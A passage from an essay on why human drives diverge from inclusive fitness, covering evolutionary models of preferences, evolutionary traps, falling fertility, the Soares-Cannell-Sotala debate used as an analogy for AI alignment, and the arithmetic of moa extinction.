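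Individuals couldn't easily fill the gap by being cleverer, either. Large brains use a lot of energy, make childbirth more dangerous and take years to mature. Some facts also can't be learned from one lifetime's experience, such as the possibility of famine after several generations of plenty.

The size of the genome sets another limit. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of letters, each carrying two bits. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) puts the total at 6 billion bits, or roughly 0.7 gigabytes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that a list of the brain's connections could take up to 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times as many. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". Genes therefore can't specify a finished brain connection by connection and have to work through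 general rules of growth. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes how the resulting brain learns much of the rest from experience.

Genes can specify complex behaviour. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders build webs and rats fear the smell of foxes without being taught. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* explores how this could work by compressing the connections of an artificial neural network into a much smaller "genome", with the aim that the network built from it performs well before any training. A wish for descendants would surely take up less space in the genome than the instructions for a web, so the genome's size can't by itself explain why people lack that wish.

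A more serious obstacle to a desire for fitness is probably that genes can attach a reward only to something the brain reliably represents. Sugar can be rewarding because taste buds respond to it, but no receptor responds to inclusive fitness. A brain would have to form the concept first, and biologists only defined it in the 1960s.

Fear of snakes is partly inborn and partly learned. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, cite experiments on monkeys that had no inborn fear of snakes but quickly became afraid after seeing another monkey frightened by one. It was much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. The monkeys apparently inherited a readiness to learn the fear of snakes but needed experience to trigger it. A similar readiness to learn a desire for fitness would be difficult for selection to produce, because an ancestral child never saw anyone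 react to a change in inclusive fitness.

### Adding ancestral experience to a wish for offspring

Rayo and Robson's own model gives likings a more favourable role than Samuelson and Swinkels' model does. They describe an employer and an employee. The employer is Nature, a metaphor for the outcome of selection. The employer knows what has worked over a long history, and the employee can see local conditions. The employer can't pass on facts but can choose what the employee enjoys.

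In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual chooses an action, and its number of offspring depends on that action and on some unknown state of the world. Ancestral experience gives one clue to the state, and the individual's own observation gives another. An individual that knew both clues could try to maximise its offspring. Rayo and Robson consider this unrealistic, because people aren't born knowing what ancestral experience revealed. Their example is that people tend to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, which helps any children they have, though hardly anyone knows that they are choosing on this basis. An individual could instead be an automaton that inherits the right response to every possible observation, but they consider this unrealistic too.

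Their theorem concerns an individual that sees only its own clue and values

offspring + an added liking that depends on the action

Under certain conditions, there is always an added liking that makes this individual choose exactly as it would if it wanted only offspring and knew both clues. The liking carries information about ancestral experience because it varies with that experience. Rayo and Robson also show that valuing offspring alone is generally not the best design, because such an individual would respond to its own clue and ignore the other one.

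For example, suppose the best amount of food to store depends on how long the winter will be, and an individual's fitness falls with the square of the error. Ancestral experience suggests ten baskets and this year's signs suggest four. If the ancestral clue is three times as precise, meaning that its errors have a third of the variance, the best estimate gives it three quarters of the weight, which makes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 baskets. Someone who wanted only offspring, and had only this year's signs to go by, would store four. If they also had a drive to store ten baskets, with a penalty of three times the square of any departure from ten, the two motives would balance at 8.5.

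The best weight on the drive depends on how precise the inherited clue is compared with the individual's own observations. If those observations were perfect, the best weight would be zero. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where polar bears worry people more than rivers do, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. A strong inherited fear of bears is rarely wrong, because there are few good reasons to approach one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, however, and whether a crossing is safe depends on things they can see.

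In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, even an individual with the best liking makes mistakes that a better reasoner would avoid. In Rayo and Robson's theorem, the added liking removes every mistake that better use of the two clues could have prevented. The individual's motives still differ from the criterion of selection, but no other motives would do better by that criterion. A difference in motives therefore need not show up in behaviour while the surroundings stay the same. Rayo and Robson add that the arrangement may no longer be the best under modern conditions, including contraception.

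The theorem assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that the state of the world affects all actions in the same direction, and that different actions don't interfere with each other. Even ordinary life doesn't fit the model exactly, because eating and sleeping compete for time.

### The missing wish for offspring

The two models explain why drives would exist alongside a desire for fitness, but not why hardly anyone has that desire. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the individual values success and also likes the option. In Rayo and Robson's, the individual values offspring and also likes certain actions. Read literally, both models predict people who enjoy food and also want as many descendants as possible.

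There are ways to close the gap. If success in the first model means surviving to reproduce, then valuing success may amount to wanting to stay alive, which nearly everyone does. Rayo and Robson note that other formulas would also work. Offspring result from the action and the state of the world, so a function of those two could lead to the same choices without including offspring. Their own formula also gives offspring less weight as ancestral experience becomes more reliable relative to the individual's own judgement, and none in the limit.

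The small-sample argument and the difficulty of attaching a reward to an abstract idea probably explain more. A desire for fitness would have been hard to encode in genes, and of little use to people who couldn't tell what increased their fitness. Sexual desire and love for one's children are directed at people one can see and touch. In a world without contraception, these two drives would have provided most of the reproductive benefit of a wish for descendants, so selection for such a wish would have been weak.

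### The present state of the theory

Most researchers now assume that likings are useful and study what they are like in detail. Robson and Robalino's survey emphasises evidence that likings exist as signals in the brain. In one experiment, two monkeys chose between certain and uncertain amounts of juice, and researchers used these choices to work out how much each amount was worth to the monkeys. When the monkeys then got juice unexpectedly, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning, fired at rates that varied with the amount of juice in much the same way as its worth to the monkeys. This supports treating the *y* of the earlier model as something physical, though the evidence comes from two animals and one kind of reward.

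Such signals are imprecise, which may be another reason why drives don't track fitness closely. In a model that Robson and Robalino describe, the brain can tell only which of a limited number of ranges an outcome falls into. With one dividing line in the best position, an individual choosing between two random outcomes picks the worse one 25 percent of the time. With nine well-placed lines, the error rate falls to 5 percent. The lines are most useful where outcomes are most common, so they have to move when circumstances change. An outcome that used to feel excellent then feels average, even if it contributes as much to reproduction as before.

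People choose things partly because they overestimate how much they will enjoy them. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that this mistake, too, may solve a problem of evolutionary design. Their book *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for September 2026, surveys the field. One of its twelve chapters covers the evolution of utility functions, and most of the others deal with impatience, risk and the way likings adapt. According to the publisher's description, economists have not agreed on what people's preferences are, despite a great many experiments.

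Some critics doubt that evolution gave people a single scale of value. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, complains that Robson's scenarios overlook other evolutionary work, including research on specialised mental mechanisms and on quick rules of thumb that use little information. A mind made of such parts might handle food, mates and danger by separate methods and never compare them on one scale. This would change the economists' account of how people choose, but the argument from ignorance would still hold, since a rule such as "eat what tastes sweet" also works for someone who doesn't know why sugar helps.

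### What the argument assumes

Human drives may be imperfectly aligned with fitness because imperfect alignment was the best design available, not because selection was incomplete. The models show that this is possible, but concluding that human drives actually are the best available requires several further assumptions.

For selection to favour drives over a desire for fitness, the individual must have useful information that selection can't build in because local conditions change faster than genes do. Without it, fixed responses would do as well. The individual must also make systematic errors in using that information, because Samuelson and Swinkels's first result means that an individual without such errors would do best by valuing reproductive success alone. The case for drives therefore rests on limits of animal brains and genomes, and AI training may not have the same limits.

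Selection must also have had enough time and variation to find the best preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a series of small changes, each an improvement, leads to them. They also assume that the success of a preference doesn't depend on how many others have it. This may be nearly true of a taste for fruit, but it can't be true of a desire for status, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls. Alger, in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models that drop this assumption, so that the success of an inherited preference depends on how individuals treat one another. In these models, the preferences that spread aren't necessarily the ones that would give the whole population the most offspring.

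Finally, the best strength for a liking depends on the mix of situations in which it evolved. In the invented example, a liking of 0.05 raises the average chance of success if more than one such situation in six is dangerous. In a population where supermarkets had reduced that share to one in twenty, the same liking would lower its owner's chance of success by an average of 0.014 each time, but it would feel the same as before.

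## How drives and reproduction come apart

A drive can stop serving reproduction without changing. Selection tunes the drive to a cue, such as sweetness, that accompanies something useful, such as energy. If the environment then changes so that the cue brings much less of the benefit, or none, animals still follow the cue because they respond to it rather than to the benefit.

### Animals that follow the wrong cue

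The best-known example is a golden-brown jewel beetle from the dry parts of Australia, whose males have been found trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are larger and can't fly. Crew, in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, dates the discovery to September 1981, when the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw this behaviour at Dongara in Western Australia.

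Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the male beetles were responding to the colour of the glass and to the light reflected by small bumps on it. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their account of a test in which they set four bottles side by side on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted them in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals. The test shows that the bottles attract males, but because the four bottles were similar, it cannot separate the effect of the colour from that of the bumps.

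The damage that a false cue does depends on how common it is and on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of golden, glinting objects that really are females, *b* the gain in expected offspring from finding one, and *c* the loss from courting anything else. Approaching such objects pays on average as long as

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, approaching is worthwhile as long as more than one object in eleven is a female, so a few bottles make little difference. But a male that won't leave a bottle may lose much more than a moment. If *c* is also 10, more than half of the objects have to be females for approaching to be worthwhile. Before there were bottles, *p* was close to 1, and a male lost nothing by refusing to let go.

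A false cue can attract an animal even more than the real thing does. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments in the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Nesting oystercatchers tried to sit on an artificial egg far bigger than their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. Selection can shape an animal's response only to things that its ancestors met. A preference for redder and thinner things led chicks to peck in the right place on real gulls, and because their ancestors never met painted rods, selection did not limit the preference to the range of real bills.

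In 2002 Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which a cue that once guided animals well leads them to choose something worse for survival or reproduction than another available option. Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih reviewed the subject in 2013 and tried to explain when new surroundings produce traps. In many known cases, a new object produces a cue that animals already follow. Some aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Roads and buildings can reflect this light more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die, according to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*. Fish, turtles and seabirds eat plastic waste that resembles their prey in colour, shape and movement.

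In other cases, animals respond to the same cue as before, but it no longer predicts reproductive success. Lake sturgeon begin spawning when the water temperature and the phase of the moon are right. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* reports that, as the climate warms, these cues can trigger spawning when fewer larvae survive.

The tendency to treat similar things alike can also help an animal survive. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* points out that it leads prey to flee from an unfamiliar predator that resembles a familiar one. An animal that responded only to exact copies of what its ancestors met would ignore the beer bottle, but it would also fail to flee from the new predator.

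Animals can escape a trap if selection changes the response or if they learn. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that selection is often too slow to keep up with changes people make, and that some traps leave no room for learning because the animal faces the choice only once in its life. For example, an insect that lays all its eggs on a road does not learn what happens to them.

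### Sweeteners and contraception

Researchers tend to call these cases traps in animals and mismatches in people. *Evolution of the polycrisis* describes this as unfortunate because it has kept the two fields apart. The paper's example of a human trap is eating too much sugar where sugar is plentiful.

Sucralose, the sweetener that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, acts on the same receptors in the tongue as sugar and tastes about 600 times as sweet, but it provides almost no energy. The drive for sweetness spread because it led people to eat foods rich in energy, and it loses that effect when it leads them to sucralose. Preferring sucralose to honey would be dangerous for a hungry forager, but it may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise drink a sugary cola.

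Harm to health is also a poor measure of harm to fitness. Much of the disease caused by overeating develops after people have had their children, so a diet can shorten people's lives without much changing how many children they have.

The beetle behaves as if the bottle were a female, but someone who buys a diet drink knows it contains no sugar and may have chosen it for that reason. The drive is for the sweet taste itself, and knowing why that taste was once useful doesn't remove the drive.

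Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving, much as sucralose lets them satisfy a taste for sugar without eating sugar, but contraception affects fitness far more directly. World fertility is now 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration, or somewhat more where many girls die before they can have children. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) cites the UN's latest fertility report as showing that fertility is below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to about 68 percent of the world's people.

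In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had fallen below replacement level for the first time, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They warn against focusing on the exact year. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* puts the gap at a few hundredths of a child per woman, and the margin of error can be larger than that.

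Contraception makes it easy to have few children, but it doesn't explain why people want small families. Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 had only 1.7 children on average, and most had finished having children before the contraceptive pill came into use in the 1960s. They already had some other motive that competed with the wish for children.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has suggested that the drive for status now leads people to choose to have fewer children. Studies cited in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* found that wealth and status went with having more children in many small-scale societies, though the pattern was far from universal. People driven to seek wealth and status, for themselves and for their children, would then have left more descendants. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education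 and prospects, but nearly all children survive whether or not their parents do so. On Kaplan's account, people still balance the number of their children against the status of each, although higher status no longer brings more grandchildren.

### Whether small families pay off later

Some researchers think that having fewer children might leave a couple with more descendants in the long run, because they can give each child more and richer children might have more descendants. For two children to do as well as four, each would have to leave twice as many descendants. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, gives the idea some support. It found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children people had and how well those children did.

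Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea in a modern country. They began with every live birth at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. After excluding people they couldn't trace and people who had emigrated permanently before age 60, they had 13,672 cohort members. They used national registers to find these people's descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children each cohort member's parents had and the occupation of the head of the household.

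Small families did bring social success. Compared with cohort members from families with seven or more children, those from families with one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. They were much more likely to go to university. The advantage was greatest when the parents were already well off, and some of it lasted to the great-grandchildren.

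Having fewer children didn't lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry, and they had no more children. When Goodman and colleagues compared cohort members with one another, they found that the number of later descendants rose with family size in a nearly straight line over the whole range, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. If a moderate number of children had produced the most descendants, the line would have risen to a peak and then fallen.

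Goodman and colleagues needed more than a count of the descendants alive in 2009, because the generations overlapped. They multiplied each descendant's expected number of future children, given their age, sex and existing children, by the share of genes that the descendant was likely to have inherited from the cohort member, then added up the results. That share is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild. Suppose a cohort member left one daughter past childbearing age, two grandchildren who could each expect one more child, and a newborn great-grandchild who could expect 1.9. The estimated fitness is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1.9, or about 0.74.

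This score had a correlation of 0.84 with the cohort member's number of children, so family size accounted for 71 percent of the variation. Some correlation was inevitable, since all later descendants come through the children. The relationship stayed linear even for the largest families, which is more informative than the correlation itself.

The educational advantage of growing up in a smaller family shrank with each generation, so it is unlikely to offset the lower number of births, even in a later century beyond the study's range. The number of children in the cohort member's parental home explained an extra 2.0 percent of the variation in education among cohort members, 1.1 percent among their children and 0.3 percent among their grandchildren.

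The study also found that descendants of higher-status parents started families later. Among the cohort members themselves, they started at about 27 instead of 26. Late births usually slow the growth of a lineage, but in a shrinking population they slow its decline. If every couple in two lineages has 1.8 children, each generation carries 90 percent as many copies of an ancestor's genes as the one before. After a century, 66 percent of the copies remain in a lineage with 25-year generations, and 70 percent in one with 30-year generations.

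Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, and they studied only people born in one part of Sweden, which has an unusually strong welfare state. The study was also observational, so part of the pattern could come from differences in health or fertility that ran in families. Where poverty still kills children, a smaller family might leave more survivors. For modern Sweden, though, the study is good evidence that people who limited their family size raised their descendants' status but reduced their own fitness.

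### What people want

People disagree about whether humans are misaligned with inclusive fitness, in large part because they measure different things. The Swedish result seems to show that humans are misaligned, but some writers on AI think the species has been very successful by the standard of its genes.

Nate Soares proposes two imaginary offers to test what people want. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that benefits your fitness in the same ways, such as by leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but that works by calculation and accounts for longer-term effects. If losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive to mates, the operation would correct for that too. In the second, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that does nothing except spread your genes, as effectively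 as those atoms can.

A person who wanted only inclusive fitness would accept both offers. Soares would refuse them and expects most people to do the same. He also asks readers to notice why they refuse, and whether they are really working out the effect on their number of descendants.

The first test is weaker, since people might refuse brain surgery because they doubt it would work as promised, which is sensible whatever they want. Distrust is a less plausible explanation in the second test, because many people would find the offer horrible even if they trusted it completely. Parents who would die for their children might still refuse to die for an entity that mass-produced their genes. Soares concedes that there is probably no small change to human psychology that would greatly raise fitness, because selection would already have found it. The tests show that people aren't pursuing fitness,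 but not how well their actual motives promote it.

Some people come close to treating reproduction as a goal in itself. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI who defends evolution's record, points to men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, some of them unpaid and a few at the risk of prison. The other participant agrees that these men probably qualify, along with women who choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare. Most men show no interest in donating sperm, although it is one of the easiest ways to have more offspring.

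Many people do want some children, however. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted them, which leaves 78 percent who had them or wanted them. Sotala argues that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. Selection also produced desires to have children and to care for them, and both are still widespread. Most people are therefore well aligned if the standard is caring about their children, but hardly anyone is if the standard is inclusive fitness. The first judgement would change if the number of people who want any children collapsed, and the second would change if men queued at sperm banks to donate without pay.

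### How many people there are

Cannell thinks only the result counts, not the motives. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, with a typical great ape species scoring 1 and humans more than 10,000. The arithmetic is about right, because there are about 8.3 billion people, according to UN estimates in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026), and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. People have helped to make apes rare, but even if there were once ten times as many chimpanzees, today's humans would outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

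Cannell states the argument more formally in the dialogue, where *E* is how well the world scores by fitness and *B* is how well it scores by what human brains pursue. For about 10,000 years people have mostly changed the world in ways that raise *B*, and *E* has become enormous. Cannell concludes that any difference between *B* and *E* can't have mattered much.

That follows for the period in question, at least if *E* means total numbers, but not for surroundings in which the two no longer rise together. For most of those 10,000 years people needed food, safety and, on farms, children's labour, so almost anything they did to satisfy their drives also tended to increase their numbers. The other participant in the dialogue objects that people built technology for their own reasons, and that a larger population was a temporary by-product.

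A commenter under Cannell's essay suggests measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and observes that only cattle do better than humans by this measure, because people breed them for food. This success is weak evidence that cattle have motives well suited to spreading their genes. The size of the human population is similarly weak evidence about human motives, although people, unlike cattle, did produce their numbers by their own efforts.

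Critics also object that selection favours variants that increase their share of the population, not their numbers. Such variants can spread even when the population shrinks as a result, as happened with the trees that shade one another. Cannell replies that share can't be the right measure either, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while spreading to all ten survivors would get a perfect score.

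Both objections are right, and together they undermine the question. The shares of all the variants in a population add up to 100 percent, whatever its size. By that measure, a gene or one person's family line can succeed or fail, but humanity as a whole cannot. To call humanity a success, Cannell needs a process that selects among species. He argues that there is one, since species also multiply and die out. His critics accept this but think that nearly all the selection that shaped the human brain took place within the species. Cannell's case would be considerably stronger if there were evidence that human motives evolved mainly because groups or species that had them outlasted the others.

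Cannell also argues from the fossil record that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of clever species that died out soon after they developed technology. Nobody has found any, but we wouldn't expect to if such intelligence is very rare. He also grants that if intelligence usually failed this way, there would seldom be anyone to discuss it.

A critic of the evolution example argued in 2026 that if our ancestors had wanted children more, they might have spent less time on everything else, and fewer people might be alive today. On this view, motives that seem misaligned with reproduction, such as curiosity or the wish to keep a community going, led people to build an industrial civilisation, and the population then grew from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion.

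One reader asked how anybody could define such a claim, let alone measure it. The critic agreed that it was the most speculative part of the argument but still thought it worth considering. A better-supported version is that selection could presumably have made people want babies more than they do, and since it didn't, a stronger desire would probably have left them with fewer surviving offspring. This explains why hunter-gatherers didn't want children more. Selection has no foresight, so industry can't be part of the explanation, though it may have been a lucky consequence. The argument would be much weaker if societies that prized large families had industrialised as early and grown as fast as the rest, but there are few clean historical comparisons.

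### How many there could be

Humanity can be numerous even if people have far fewer children than they could. Cannell's opponent in the dialogue prefers to measure success by asking whether people would have had more children if they had simply been trying to. Many people clearly would have, because they avoid pregnancy when they have sex even though they could afford to raise a child. The Swedish study supports this, since the cohort members with the most children also had the most later descendants, and most people had far fewer children than those members did.

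Cannell answers that many animals never reproduce, and that the effect on selection is the same whether an animal died young or chose not to breed. That is true, but the reason matters for the comparison with AI, which is about what a system tries to do once it has the means.

The size of the shortfall depends on whose behaviour is assumed to change. One man who donated sperm as often as clinics allowed might have a hundred times as many children as his neighbours. If all men did the same, they would be competing for the same pregnancies, and the average man would gain almost nothing. The number of children women can bear limits total births, and women's shortfall is smaller than the single donor's, though still several children each.

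Sotala accepts that people have fewer children than they could but denies that this is new. Hunter-gatherers had no modern contraceptives, but many practised infanticide. Sotala's examples come from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how societies raise their young. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, since a family moving through dangerous forest could carry and guard only a limited number of them. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide, often because the mother wasn't yet in a settled marriage. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family no more than three children.

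Farmers wanted more children than foragers did because their children could work from a young age. Sotala infers that people have always weighed having children against other things, and that the balance depends on circumstances. Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is now returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, modern families are small because people are responding as foragers did to similar conditions.

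The figures show convincingly that limiting families is an ancient practice, but it may not always have had the same effect on fitness. A forager who tried to carry two infants might have lost both, so giving up one could leave her with more surviving children. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are many predators, and so conceive the next one later. In Sweden, the children people decided not to have would almost certainly have survived and had children of their own. The same balancing of motives could therefore have raised fitness among foragers and lowered it in Sweden.

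Populations could still grow even when infanticide was frequent. At the Ayoreo rate, a woman who gave birth eight times would have kept about five of the babies, not counting deaths from other causes. A commenter on Sotala's essay guessed that foragers at least replaced themselves, and over the long run they must have, since their descendants are still here.

Two kinds of evidence would change the conclusion on this measure. If studies like the Swedish one found that moderate-sized families left the most great-grandchildren in other countries too, people would be doing better than they seem to be. If records showed that foragers also had fewer children than they could easily have raised, Sotala would be right that nothing important has changed, but humans would always have fallen short of their possible fitness.

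### How many there will be

The United Nations (2024) expects the world population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, partly because so many people are still young, and then to fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from an estimate of about 30 percent a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056. On any of these forecasts, there will still be billions of people in 2100, thousands of times the number of chimpanzees today. The decline would have to continue for centuries before humans could be judged a reproductive failure.

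Selection might stop the population decline that low fertility causes. Suppose that 1 percent of people belong to groups whose women have four surviving children each, while other women average 1.6, and that children always follow their parents' example. The population falls to 57 percent of its starting size after four generations. It grows again in the fifth, when about half of the people are descended from the original 1 percent.

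The calculation depends on children following their parents in family size, which they barely did in Sweden. Cohort members from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than those from families of one or two, which is within the margin of error. Groups that deliberately keep apart, such as the Amish, hold on to their habits better. A commenter under Cannell's essay doubts that any group is immune, and suspects that differences in family size now come mostly from culture, which can change much faster than genes. Good evidence that large families persist over many generations, for genetic or cultural reasons, would make a long decline unlikely.

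Cannell rejects all forecasts as evidence, because arguing that humans are misaligned with fitness on the grounds that AI or some other invention will one day wipe them out assumes the disaster that the example was supposed to help predict. The other participant replies that what people want now is already some evidence of what they will do once they have more power. They hope to see DNA copying end altogether, and find the idea of a human race made up entirely of one's own copies repulsive.

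People with such wishes and the means to fulfil them might settle other planets and multiply far beyond the UN's projections, or they might give up biological reproduction altogether. If they gave it up, human DNA would die out, but human traits might still be passed on.

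## How hunting for food exterminated large animals

People hunted the moa to extinction while their taste for meat was still helping them raise children. The birds bred too slowly to replace the ones people ate, and many other large animals were vulnerable for the same reason.

According to *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivations governing prey choice by hunters*, people who hunt for the bushmeat trade often choose large mammals because they give more meat for the effort and are easier to spot in open country. But these animals tend to have few young and live far apart, so hunters can deplete their populations quickly.

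### The arithmetic of a slow breeder

Ecologists often describe a herd's growth with the logistic equation. A small herd with plenty of food grows at its maximum rate, *r*. Growth slows as the herd approaches *K*, the largest number the land can feed. If hunters take a share *h* of the herd each year, then for a herd of *N* animals

yearly change in *N* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) − *h* × *N*

The herd stops changing when growth equals the number killed, which happens at

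*N* = *K*(1 − *h*/*r*)

When hunting thins a herd, each remaining animal has more food, so the herd breeds faster until births make up for the kills. But the herd can't grow faster than its maximum rate, *r*. If the hunting rate, *h*, equals or exceeds *r*, the herd can't hold steady at any size, and it dies out.

Suppose the land can feed 10,000 animals and *r* is 5 percent a year, roughly the maximum for elephants. Hunters who take 4 percent of the herd a year end up with a stable herd of 2,000. Hunters who take 6 percent reduce the herd to 5,000 in about 15 years, 1,000 in about 90, 100 in about 290, and a single animal in about 740. If *r* were 50 percent, as it can be for wild pigs, taking 6 percent would leave 8,800 animals, and the hunters might never notice their effect.

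Hunting harder can also bring in less meat in the long run. In the herd with *r* at 5 percent, hunters who take 4 percent kill 400 animals in the first year but only 80 a year once the herd has shrunk to 2,000. If they took 2.5 percent, the herd would settle at 5,000 and they could kill 125 a year indefinitely. The heavier hunting brings in more food only in the early years.

A herd can take a very long time to die out if *h* is only just above *r*. If *h* is 5.1 percent a year, the herd takes about 1,100 years to fall to 100 animals and, by the same calculation, another 4,200 to fall to one. A real herd of 100 would probably disappear much sooner through disease, bad weather or a run of male births. Even so, the decline could be far too slow for any one generation of hunters to notice.

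### Why scarcity doesn't protect the prey

To take a constant share of the herd, hunters must hunt equally hard however few animals are left, even though a herd a tenth of the size yields a tenth of the kills. A predator that depends on one kind of prey can't keep this up, because it starves when the prey gets scarce. Then *h* falls below *r* and the prey recovers. The same would happen with people who had nothing else to eat.

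Hunters might also give up before they starved. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* describes the usual expectation in economics that each animal takes more effort to find as a species gets rarer, so hunting stops being worthwhile before the last ones are dead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large animal provides 100 kilograms of meat and a day's hunting uses the energy in 2 kilograms. Hunting only that animal is then worthwhile only while the chance of killing one is above 2 percent a day.

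Now suppose that the same day's walk also brings in 3 kilograms of small birds, roots and shellfish. The hunter then goes out whether or not any large animals are left, and kills any that turn up, because a large animal is still worth killing on sight however rare it becomes.

Branch, Lobo and Purcell (2013), in *Opportunistic exploitation*, argue that fishing, hunting and logging can all drive species to extinction in the same way. People take the most valuable species first and make it rare. They then live off more common species but still take the rare one whenever they come across it. Thurner, Converse and Branch (2021), in *Modeling opportunistic exploitation*, found that the danger to the rare species depended mainly on how abundant the common one was and how much money it brought in, and less on how easy it was to catch and how fast it bred.

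Other food also allows the number of hunters to grow while the prey declines. If hunters start by taking 1 percent of a herd each year, and their population grows by 1 percent a year, the share they take passes 5 percent after about 160 years, without anyone hunting harder than earlier generations did.

### The moa

Polynesian voyagers reached New Zealand in the thirteenth or early fourteenth century and found nine species of moa. The birds lived long, had few young and had never met a predator as efficient as a human. The settlers also ate fish, shellfish, seals and smaller birds, so they could keep hunting moa after moa became scarce.

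Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* reports a 2014 study by Richard Holdaway and colleagues, who estimated how many people there were. The earliest signs of people, at Wairau Bar on the South Island, lie just above volcanic ash from an eruption in about 1314. From the genes of living Māori, the researchers estimated that about 400 people had founded the population. They then simulated its growth to the roughly 100,000 people living in New Zealand when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. In their simulation, there were about 1,500 people at the height of moa hunting, or one for every 100 square kilometres. The moa were gone within 120 years.

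That is at most five moa generations, which gave the birds little chance to evolve a defence. Suppose that one moa in a hundred had been born wary of people and that wary birds left 50 percent more surviving young than the others. After five generations, only about 7 percent of moa would have been wary.

George Perry and colleagues dated the extinction from moa remains, using the most precise of the 653 radiocarbon dates they assessed, according to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014). They estimated when people arrived by dating Pacific rat droppings and seeds that rats had gnawed, because the rats came with the settlers. They concluded that people settled in the mid-thirteenth century and that the last moa died between 1420 and 1470, most likely in the early 1440s. Holdaway's group concluded that the birds were gone by 1425, according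 to Science Media Centre's *Second study confirms moa’s rapid extinction caused by early settlers*. The groups disagree by more than half a century about when people arrived, but both concluded that moa disappeared less than 200 years later.

Perry's group also worked out how much hunting this would have required. They assumed a starting population of about 58,000 moa and 100 settlers, whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year. If each person ate about five birds a year, moa would have been extinct within 200 years. The settlers would have killed about 500 birds in the first year, less than 1 percent of the total. After 150 years, some 445 people would have been killing about 2,200 birds a year, nearly 4 percent of the original number and a much larger share of those still alive.

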